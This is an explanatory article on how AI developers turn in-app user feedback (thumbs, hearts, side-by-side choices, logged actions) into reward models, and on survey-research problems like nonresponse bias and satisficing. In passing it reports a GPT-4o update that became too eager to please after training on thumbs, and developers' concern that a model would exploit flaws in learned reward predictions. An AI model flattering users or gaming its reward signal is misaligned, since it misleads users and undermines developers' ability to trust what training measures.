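# Learning human values from quick in-app responses

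## What do AI products ask their users, and how do the answers reach a model?

Most AI chatbots and assistants ask their users for quick judgments. Users may see a thumbs up and a thumbs down under each answer, two answers side by side with a request to pick the better one, or a small box with a question about how the session is going. An in-app response is a judgment of this kind that a user gives inside the product, usually with a single tap. Developers use these responses to compare versions of a model, find where a model fails and, at some companies, train the next version.

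Learning from in-app responses is an offshoot of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people judge a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they approved. Paid annotators have done most of the judging, and according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces still generate the data for the most popular models. But users are unpaid and numerous, and they bring real problems instead of test questions. This makes their responses attractive to companies that want people to like their models, and to anyone who hopes to learn on a large scale what people value. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what the product asks and what the developer does with the answers.

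### The forms of in-app response

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are among the most common forms of feedback. ChatGPT, Claude and Google AI Studio (a website where developers try out Google's models) all have them. The user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. In *Lecture 8*, a talk that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes the rating as a single bit of information, up or down, with no reason attached. Some products let the user add a reason. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, the company also records any category the user ticks and any comment the user writes.

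In Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, users can also press and hold an answer and pick a heart from a menu. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Hearts are more common in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

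In comparison mode, the product answers the same request twice and asks the user which answer is better. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes ChatGPT's question as "Which response do you prefer?" Google uses the same kind of screen in AI Studio, called Inline Preference Voting. Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, also lets people declare a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and the choice the user has to make anyway also counts as a vote.

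The one-tap session rating covers a whole session, so it gives less detail than a rating of a single response. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" A low rating shows that something went wrong in the session, but not where. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company stores the rating without any of the conversation, treats it as a measure of satisfaction with the product, and cannot use it to train models. Claude Code may then separately ask for permission to look at the transcript. When a user gives a thumbs up or down in Claude, by contrast, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation.

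### What products log without asking, and what annotators do for pay

AI products also log behaviour that doesn't answer a question, such as regenerating a response or continuing to chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta improved the company's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Besides hearts, thumbs and written comments, the team tracked whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

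The code editor Cursor makes the most use of logged behaviour. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how an accepted or ignored suggestion can become a reward. If the developers want the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, they can give it 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. When the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore gains points on average by showing suggestions with a 40% chance of acceptance and loses points by showing those with a 10% chance. (Cursor's real formula is more complicated.) *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani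 and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to the work of Composer, its coding agent, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Tests of the method tracked whether the agent's edits stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

Logged behaviour has some value as evidence because a programmer who accepts bad code has to deal with the results, whereas a careless thumbs up has no consequences for the user. But the behaviour is hard to interpret. People may keep chatting because the last answer delighted them, or because it missed the point and they have to ask again.

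Unlike users, paid annotators work from written instructions, often long ones that cover corner cases and priorities, and someone checks their work. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as worth about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches. Annotators can also give more detailed ratings than companies would ask of their users. In Anthropic's early work, annotators compared each pair of model answers on an eight-point scale, although the developers kept only which answer was better for training.

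In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) describe the tradeoff between feedback from users and feedback from annotators. Users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, while an annotator may know nothing about the subject. But nobody pays users to be careful, and the usual checks are hard to apply to them. A company can test annotators by giving them a question with a known answer or asking the same question twice, but it can't choose what its users ask. At Meta, Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward and gave user signals a supporting role, because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

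### From a tap to a training label

When a user rates a chatbot's reply, the product first saves a record. At Google, a record from AI Studio's main chat screen includes the conversation, any uploaded files, the model's answer, the rating, and technical details such as which model answered and with what settings. If the user chose between answers, the record also includes the rejected one. OpenAI keeps the context too. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs up or down on one answer lets the company train on the whole conversation.

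The developers then reduce the record to a form an algorithm can learn from. For a comparison, Cai and Li write the result as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and a label that is 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. The label leaves out everything else the user thought, including how much better the preferred answer was and whether it was any good. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong.

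The label for a single answer is even simpler. Han and colleagues labeled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a 0 could mean that the user hated the answer or that they liked it and moved on. Each of their million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the reply and the label.

With one heart per thousand messages, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart", and learn nothing. The team therefore overrepresented the hearts until they made up 10% of the examples, which multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111. If the extra hearts are otherwise typical, an answer that the trained model scores at 50% actually has about a 0.9% chance of getting a heart. The scores still rank answers in the same order, which is what the developers need, but a score is not the share of users who would love the answer.

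### How labels become scores

Next, a reward model learns from the labels to predict human approval, so it can score answers that no one has rated. A tap on one birthday message can therefore affect the answers given to people who never tap anything.

For pairs, the usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the formula turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

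$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that the user picks A. If the user picks A, the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the user picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap by more than twice as much. Over many votes, the gap settles where the predictions match the votes, so if 69 users in 100 choose A over B, it ends up near 0.8.

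The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. A reward model of this kind can rank two answers without measuring whether either is good enough.

Thumbs and hearts come one at a time, so there is no gap to work with, and developers use a binary classifier instead. The model gives the answer a score *u*, converts it into a probability *p* that the user will tap, and pays a penalty that depends on what the user did (*s* is 1 for a tap and 0 for none):

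$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\left[\,s\ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A score of −1.39 corresponds to a 20% chance of a thumbs up. If the user gives a thumbs up, the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and training raises the score for answers like this one. If the user doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and training lowers the score slightly. Nie and colleagues trained a classifier of this type for most of the signals they tried, with separate ones for thumbs up and thumbs down.

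The pairwise method cancels out the effect of a person's generosity or good mood, because both answers in a pair respond to the same request from the same person at the same moment. The classifier doesn't correct for such differences. Meta's team found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict labels well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of how good the answer is.

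Some methods skip the reward model. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model directly on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but he says developers do not use such alternatives much.

### What developers do with the scores

The most direct use is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Han and colleagues drew four answers per prompt and trained the model on the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They combined their reward model for hearts, weighted 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, with reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), both trained on data from annotators. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also added thumbs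 up and thumbs down as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

A more cautious use of the scores is to choose training examples, a procedure known as rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep only the best one, provided it scores above a threshold. They then train the next version of the model to imitate the answers they kept. Meta's character team used its predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation as additional scores in this process. It kept them out of reinforcement learning because Nie and colleagues judged that the model would learn to exploit the predictions' flaws.

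The responses can also help companies decide whether to release a model, without training anything. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. This requires only counting, not a reward model. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that they could do part of this evaluation before any user saw the candidate. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the correlation is strong. They recommend blocking a release when the score falls. They also warn that the score, which predicts hearts, mainly captures positive tone, and they want separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety alongside it.

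### Liking, preferring and valuing

Value learning means inferring what people value from what they say or do, so that an AI system can act on it. This is more ambitious than predicting taps. For example, a novelist might show a chatbot her first chapter and tap the heart because she likes its warm praise. If the praise appears next to a blunt critique and she has to choose, her choice is evidence of which she prefers at that moment. But she may value becoming a better writer, even if she dislikes the critique and picks the praise. Lambert cites two economists on the gaps between choices, preferences and values. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as the novelist does if she wishes criticism stung less. The reward model receives only the tap, and how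 much approval can reveal about values is contested.

### Two ideas from survey research

A rating box is a very short survey question, and survey researchers have studied for decades how people answer such questions. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that people who collect training data should use their findings. They start from a standard account in which people understand the question, retrieve the relevant information, form a judgment, and then report it using the options given.

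Comparison mode shows how much can go wrong before a user's feedback reaches a model. For example, a chatbot might offer two answers to someone who asks whether a cough medicine is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets.

- **Understand.** "Which do you prefer?" might mean which is more accurate, or clearer, or more reassuring. The screen doesn't say.
- **Retrieve.** The user needs to have taken in both answers and to know something about the drugs. Someone who did know would probably not have asked.
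- **Judge.** One answer is easier to follow and the other is more careful, and the user has to weigh the two somehow.
- **Report.** If both answers seem wrong, a screen with two buttons has no place to put that.

People go back and forth between the steps and skip some. Eckman and colleagues note that answers to opinion questions are especially easy to sway, because people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever the question and its context suggest.

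The other idea is total survey error, a way of listing everything that can make a survey's result differ from the truth. It divides errors into those of representation, which concern who answers, and those of measurement, which concern what they say. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, applies the scheme to the labelling of training data, and it also fits in-app responses fairly well. Representation errors can arise because some people never see the question (users can turn off Claude Code's session survey, for example), the product picks which sessions to interrupt, and most people who see the question ignore it. Measurement errors can arise when the question doesn't capture what the developer wants to know or the person answers it wrongly.

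A survey estimates a number for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a training set teaches a model a pattern to apply to new cases. In-app responses serve both purposes, since a developer can count thumbs before a release and also train a reward model on them. Eckman and colleagues argue that both uses need accurate answers from a suitable range of people.

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and half of them find it useful. If 4% of the satisfied readers and 2% of the dissatisfied ones tap thumbs up or thumbs down, 20 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied people respond. If they all report accurately, approval comes out at 67% instead of 50% because of who answered. If 3 of the 10 dissatisfied people instead tap thumbs up by habit or by accident, approval rises to 77%. With a million readers who behaved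 the same way, the reported margin of error would be much smaller, but approval would still come out at 77%.

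## Who answers, and what can be read into silence?

Approval in that example came out too high partly because satisfied readers were more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones. Survey researchers call this nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't on the matter being asked about. Pollsters choose whom to contact and can follow up with those who don't reply, whereas users who give in-app responses select themselves.

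### How few respond, and who they are

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted how often Google programmers rated responses in a coding chat. Over nine weeks in the spring of 2025, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs up or down about 200 times, on 0.6% of messages and in 2% of conversations. The study left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, so these were regular users. Meta's hearts are rarer, at 0.1% of messages.

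Asking a direct question gets more answers. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for searching population health data that displayed "Was this useful?" above its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users answered 47 times out of 354, or 13%. People who have agreed to take part in a study answer even more often. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants who had been told to rate each completed analysis submitted 96 ratings for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. The share of completed analyses that were rated was probably higher, because one analysis could take several conversations.

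Researchers know less about who responds. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

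The survey is also affected by the problem it studies. Its respondents came from social media, AI forums and a paid panel, and according to the paper they don't represent any wider group. Three-quarters said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and over half of those said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. Google's logs show much lower rates. Either the survey attracted enthusiasts or people remember rating far more often than they do.

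Whether people respond depends on their mood as well as their habits. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 interactions that Claude's users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. They suspect that people mostly rate answers that were notably good or notably bad. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of follow-up messages from the programmers at Google, and found that about 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. They suggest that a complaint can get the programmer a better answer, while thanks usually can't. So a company may receive mostly praise through ratings but more criticism than praise through follow-up messages.

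The best evidence on how mood affects who answers comes from eBay. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales, and 99% of their comments were positive. Because buyer and seller could each rate the other, the paper could sort the sales into 25 patterns by who commented, what they said and who went first. It then estimated which mix of private experiences would best explain how often each pattern occurred. By this estimate, only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Very dissatisfied buyers were more likely to comment than mildly dissatisfied ones, who tended to stay silent.

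Some eBay buyers stayed silent because they feared that a seller would respond to a bad rating by giving them one. A chatbot can't retaliate, so eBay's numbers don't apply to chatbots. But a user who is slightly disappointed by a chatbot also has little to gain from saying so.

### What silence can mean

Users of the health-data assistant gave 29 of its 354 requests a thumbs up and 18 a thumbs down, and left 307 unrated. Overall satisfaction could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if users were dissatisfied with every unrated request, to 95%, if they were satisfied with all of them. Approval was 62% among the rated requests, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range for all requests.

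Users' behaviour tells us a little about what silence means. Users opened the results in 83% of the cases they rated positively, 50% of those they rated negatively and 64% of those they didn't rate. The silent users therefore look like a mixture of satisfied and dissatisfied people. If satisfied people open results equally often whether or not they rate, and the same is true of dissatisfied people, about 43% of the silent cases were satisfactory. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 47 ratings, but it doesn't support treating silence as either approval or rejection.

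Treating silence as a 0, as Meta did with its heart labels, is a stronger assumption than it looks. If people only give hearts to answers they love, the chance of a heart has two parts:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user loves the answer}) \times P(\text{user taps, given that they love it})$$

A model trained on these labels predicts the share of users who love an answer multiplied by the share of those users who tap the heart. The second share varies between answers, so the model doesn't reliably rank answers by how many people love them. Suppose 90% of users love a fix for a spreadsheet formula, but only 0.02% of those tap the heart because the rest have gone back to the spreadsheet. Suppose also that 40% love a warm goodnight message and 0.5% of those tap. The goodnight message gets about eleven times as many hearts per message, although fewer than half as many people love it.

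Han and colleagues saw a version of this at Meta. Users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried using a safety classifier to filter these examples from the training data. This barely helped, so they relied on their safety reward model instead.

Counting silence against someone can still be useful when most people respond. eBay shows the percentage of each seller's ratings that are positive. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes an alternative by the economists Nosko and Tadelis, who divide positive ratings by all transactions, so that silence lowers a seller's score. For the coin auctions, the usual measure gives 99% and theirs gives 67%, and the estimated 78.9% lies between them. The same calculation for the coding chat at Google would put satisfaction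 below 1%, because nearly everyone was silent whatever they thought.

A developer can also look for opinions in the follow-up messages of users who leave no rating. Nam and colleagues automatically labeled about 8% of messages as positive or negative, 13 times as many as the thumbs provided. When two people checked a sample by hand, the automatic label matched theirs 75% of the time. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried training on what users said in these messages, for example that they wanted clarification. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Follow-up messages also have a selection problem, because users who get a good answer and leave don't write one.

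### Why a large number of responses may be worth very little

People usually hope that collecting enough responses will make up for flaws in the responses. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out exactly when it does.

Write *G* = 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and *R* = 1 for a user who responds and 0 for one who doesn't. Let *f* be the share of users who respond. The average of *G* among responders differs from the average among all users by the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Putting these together gives Meng's identity:

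$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of *G*, which measures how much users differ. The square root shrinks as more of the population responds. ρ is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between responding and being satisfied across the whole population. Under random sampling it is zero on average. The identity is exact and requires no assumption about why people respond, but it does require their answers to be true. Careless or strategic taps add further error.

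Suppose 70% of a product's million users are satisfied, and 0.2% of dissatisfied users respond, compared with 0.05% of satisfied users. The product then receives 600 responses from dissatisfied users and 350 from satisfied ones, so only 37% of responders are satisfied, an error of −33 percentage points. With *f* = 0.00095, the square root is 32.4, and σ is 0.458, so ρ must be about −0.022. A correlation that small would look negligible on a scatter plot, but the square root multiplies it by 32. The correlation is small because almost everyone in both groups stays silent.

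To judge what such data are worth, ask how many randomly chosen users would give an equally large error on average. A random sample of *m* users has an average squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error, σ² cancels, and the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In the example, this is 0.00095 ÷ 0.00050, or about 2. The company learns as much about the share of satisfied users from the 950 responses as it would from two randomly chosen users who both answered.

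Having more users doesn't help. With 100 million users and the same response rates, the company would receive 95,000 responses and the usual margin of error would shrink from about 3 points to 0.3, but the effective sample size would still be 2. Meng calls this the big data paradox. Raising everyone's response rate by the same factor doesn't help either, because the 37% depends only on dissatisfied users being four times as likely to respond.

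Meng gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

### The vaccine surveys

The data defect correlation is usually unknowable, because computing it requires the true average that the survey set out to find. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a rare exception. It compares three surveys that asked about first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine between January and May 2021 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of adults who had received one.

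| Survey | Whom it invited | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

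The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC's figure. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Bradley and colleagues calculated that sample size from the total error, which includes any inaccurate answers as well as the effect of who responded.

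Small surveys aren't accurate just because they are small. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys in the comparison also missed the benchmark. Axios–Ipsos did well because its organisers worked to recruit a suitable range of people. The comparison is also generous to AI products, because Delphi–Facebook invited a random sample of Facebook users and adjusted the results afterwards, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings involve neither step. No agency publishes a count of satisfied chatbot users that would reveal the error in those ratings.

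### What the remedies assume

A developer can do what Axios–Ipsos did on a small scale, by choosing sessions at random and asking about those. This stops the keenest users from volunteering as often as they like, and the developer knows exactly who didn't answer, but it doesn't make people answer. Say the product with 70% satisfaction asks about 10,000 random sessions, and 12% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied ones reply. The 1,290 replies put satisfaction at 65%, and they are about as accurate as 80 random answers would be. That is a big improvement on 2, but it comes entirely from the two groups' response rates being closer together. A prompt that appeared only after long sessions, or only to people who hadn't switched it off, would lose some of the benefit. The developer also has to decide whether to sample sessions or users, since sampling sessions gives heavy users more weight.

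Weighting counts some of the existing responses more than others. If coding makes up half of all sessions but 80% of responses, the developer can give coding responses less weight and the others more. With 60% satisfaction in coding and 80% elsewhere, this corrects the overall figure from 64% to 70%. Weighting assumes that, within each kind of session, people who respond are as satisfied as those who don't. That assumption fails whenever dissatisfaction itself prompts people to respond. If 70% of users are satisfied in both coding and other sessions, but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, the responses from each group will show about 37% satisfaction, and so will any weighted average of them.

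Weighting can leave large errors, as the vaccine surveys show. Delphi–Facebook weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample against 39% of adults. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender alone, as Delphi–Facebook had done, and the result was 2 points too high. Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from whom they had reached. AI companies have one advantage over pollsters, because their logs cover silent users as well as responders. They can therefore weight by task, session length or how often someone regenerated an answer, which helps to the extent that these are correlated with satisfaction.

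The developer can estimate the missing opinions by following up with people who didn't answer. In the random-prompt example, 8,710 users ignored the question. The developer could pick 500 of them at random and try harder to get an answer, perhaps with a personal email and a small payment. If all 500 reply, about 71% will say they were satisfied. Weighting each group by its share of users (13% answered the prompt, with 65% satisfied, and 87% ignored it, with about 71% satisfied) gives the correct 70%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

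This approach works without a theory of why people were silent, but only if nearly all of the 500 reply. If half refuse, the developer knows nothing about people like those who refused, who make up about 44% of the original sample. The approach also assumes that the payment doesn't make people kinder and that they still remember the session. The genomics study suggests that high response rates are possible when people have agreed to take part, though such people may not be typical users.

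### When a comparison survives the bias

Developers often care less about the true level of satisfaction than about which of two models is better. A bias that makes the measured level wrong may still leave the comparison correct. Among responders, the odds of being satisfied are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate. If that ratio is the same for both models, it cancels when the developer compares the odds, and the better model still scores higher.

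Random assignment of users to the two models, at the same time and with the same buttons, makes this more plausible because both groups start with the same mix of people. It can't guarantee it, since the models themselves may affect who responds. In these made-up results, A is the product from the earlier example:

| Model | Truly satisfied | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Satisfied share of responders |
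|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 37% |
| B, more useful | 75% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 43% |
| C, friendlier but less useful | 65% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 43% |

B does satisfy more people than A, although the measured gap is 6 points and the true gap is 5. C satisfies fewer people than A but gets the same score as B, because its friendliness makes satisfied users more likely to tap. We can't tell B from C using the responses, or using a reward model that predicts them accurately. Meta's heart model forecast the results of live tests well, but a change in people's willingness to give hearts would affect both the forecasts and the results.

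Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models suit different people. Suppose coders make up 20% of users but 80% of responders, and a new model raises satisfaction by 5 points among coders and lowers it by 5 points among everyone else. Overall satisfaction falls by 3 points, but satisfaction among responders rises by 3, even if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Weighting responses by task would correct this error.

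Comparisons over time are riskier than simultaneous ones, because the users, the interface and the tasks may all have changed. The share of thumbs up in Claude's ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better models may well explain the rise, but software development, the largest category, also made up a shrinking share of the rated interactions, and Sharma and colleagues note that users may have changed which interactions they choose to rate. They consider trends in the data informative but not definitive, and advise against comparing absolute rates in the data with those for Claude's general traffic.

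The vaccine surveys support that caution about trends, since Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse both overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. In March, their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' overall estimates had got worse. A developer can't tell from the responses alone whether a survey's rankings or its overall estimates are getting better or worse.

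A second measure that doesn't depend on who taps can help check users' ratings. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), quoted in National Review, found that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than other messages, both in users' own ratings and in a classifier's estimates of user satisfaction. If the difference had appeared only in users' ratings, the reason might have been that people who ask for advice are more willing to give a thumbs up.

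## What happens when people answer with as little effort as possible?

Knowing who responds only helps if their responses reflect what they think. Working out which of two long answers is better can take several minutes, while tapping a button takes a second, so many people won't bother to compare them carefully. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of doing the work an accurate one needs.

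### Krosnick's theory

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon's work on how people make decisions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, applies it to the four steps of answering a question (understand, retrieve, judge and report). Satisficing ranges by degrees from weak to strong. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment and look for any answer that will seem reasonable, or just pick one.

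Suppose an analyst has to send out a sales report by noon and asks a chatbot to fix a database query. The chatbot shows two answers of about 300 words each and asks which is better. To answer accurately, she would have to read both, run both queries and compare the results. If she satisfices weakly, she reads the first answer, decides it looks fine, glances at the second and picks the first. If she satisfices strongly, she picks the longer one without reading either, because she wants the screen to go away. The developer gets the same kind of label in each case.

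Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is harder, the person is less able to do it, or the person is less motivated. All three matter here:

- **Difficulty.** The analyst has to remember one answer while reading the other, and the deadline distracts her.
- **Ability.** People do better on topics they have practice in thinking about. If she knows databases well, she may spot a mistake in seconds. If she asked because she doesn't, trying harder may not help much.
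- **Motivation.** People try harder when they care about the topic and believe that their answers will have useful consequences. She cares about her report, but once she has a query that works, she has little reason to care which answer the company thinks she preferred.

The theory also predicts which shortcuts people will take. They may choose the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question asserts (acquiescence), give a safe answer such as the middle of a scale, or answer at random.

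### What surveys have found

Krosnick argues that people prefer the first reasonable option because they tend to look for reasons in favour of each option as they read it. Since most options in a questionnaire are reasonable, they usually find one. By the time they reach the later options, they are tired or have already stopped. He cites seven studies in which people read the options and the order affected their answers. In all seven, options were chosen more often when they came early. Order effects were generally stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. But one study found that they were no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant, which the theory would not predict.

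Low effort can also distort what a survey shows about values. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) analysed a survey in which about 470 American adults rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Almost 10% of them gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 11% did so for all but one or two. In the full sample, valuing conformity and valuing self-direction were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. As the researchers removed more of the people who gave similar ratings to everything, the correlation became more negative, reaching as much as −0.47. A minority of undiscriminating answers was therefore enough to hide an apparent tradeoff between the two values. However, some of those people may sincerely have thought that every quality was extremely important, and removing them tends to make the correlation more negative whatever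 their reasons.

Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 0.3 seconds per word of the question. The 5,523 members of a Dutch online panel sped on an average of 15 out of 54 questions. People who were in the fastest quarter in both halves of the survey gave the same answer to every statement in an average of 1.9 of the 8 grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else.

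That is only a correlation, but there is also experimental evidence. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments in which people who answered too fast saw a message asking them to take their time. They sped less on later questions and gave the same answer down a grid less often, and one subgroup made fewer mistakes in simple arithmetic. So at least some of the fast answers had been careless.

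### A model of inattentive users

Cai and Li describe carelessness in comparison mode with a single number for each user, η, which they call attentiveness. If *p* is the chance that a fully attentive user would choose answer A, then

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user with η = 1 always chooses carefully, and a user with η = 0 chooses at random. A user with η = 0.25 behaves as if they judged a quarter of the comparisons carefully and guessed the rest.

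Suppose attentive users would choose A 70% of the time. If everyone has an attentiveness of 0.25, A wins 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 55%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 5. The margin of error falls only with the square root of the number of responses, so a developer needs about 16 times as many responses to detect the smaller lead. For a result two standard errors from 50%, that means about 400 responses instead of 25.

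Discarding inattentive users' answers would be cheaper if the developer could identify those users. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers in each comparison from different models, one of which is known to be better. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more than half the time, while those who guess will choose them half the time. If the better model wins 80% of attentive users' comparisons, someone who picks it 40 times out of 50 looks fully attentive. Someone who picks it 26 times out of 50 gets an attentiveness score of (0.52 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.07.

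Luck makes these scores unreliable. About one in ten people who toss a coin 50 times will get at least 30 heads, which corresponds to a score of 0.33 or more. The algorithm allows for this by using everyone's choices to interpret each person's. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, then calculates how likely each level is for each user, given their choices. It revises the guess to fit those results and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The developer keeps the users who are probably attentive and trains on their choices.

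Cai and Li tested this on simulated users. With 200 users making 50 choices each, the worst of the estimates was off by 12% or 20%, depending on how attentiveness varied in the simulation. With 800 users making 200 choices each, the error was 0.5% or less. They then trained language models on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In eight tests, this raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 8 percentage points compared with training on everyone's choices. In one test, the win rate rose from 63% to 67%.

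However, the tests favoured the method, because the same reward model generated the simulated users' careful choices and determined which answers won. The filter was therefore good at recovering that model's rankings from data with random choices added, but this doesn't tell us whether real users would prefer the result.

### Why low attentiveness can look like a small difference

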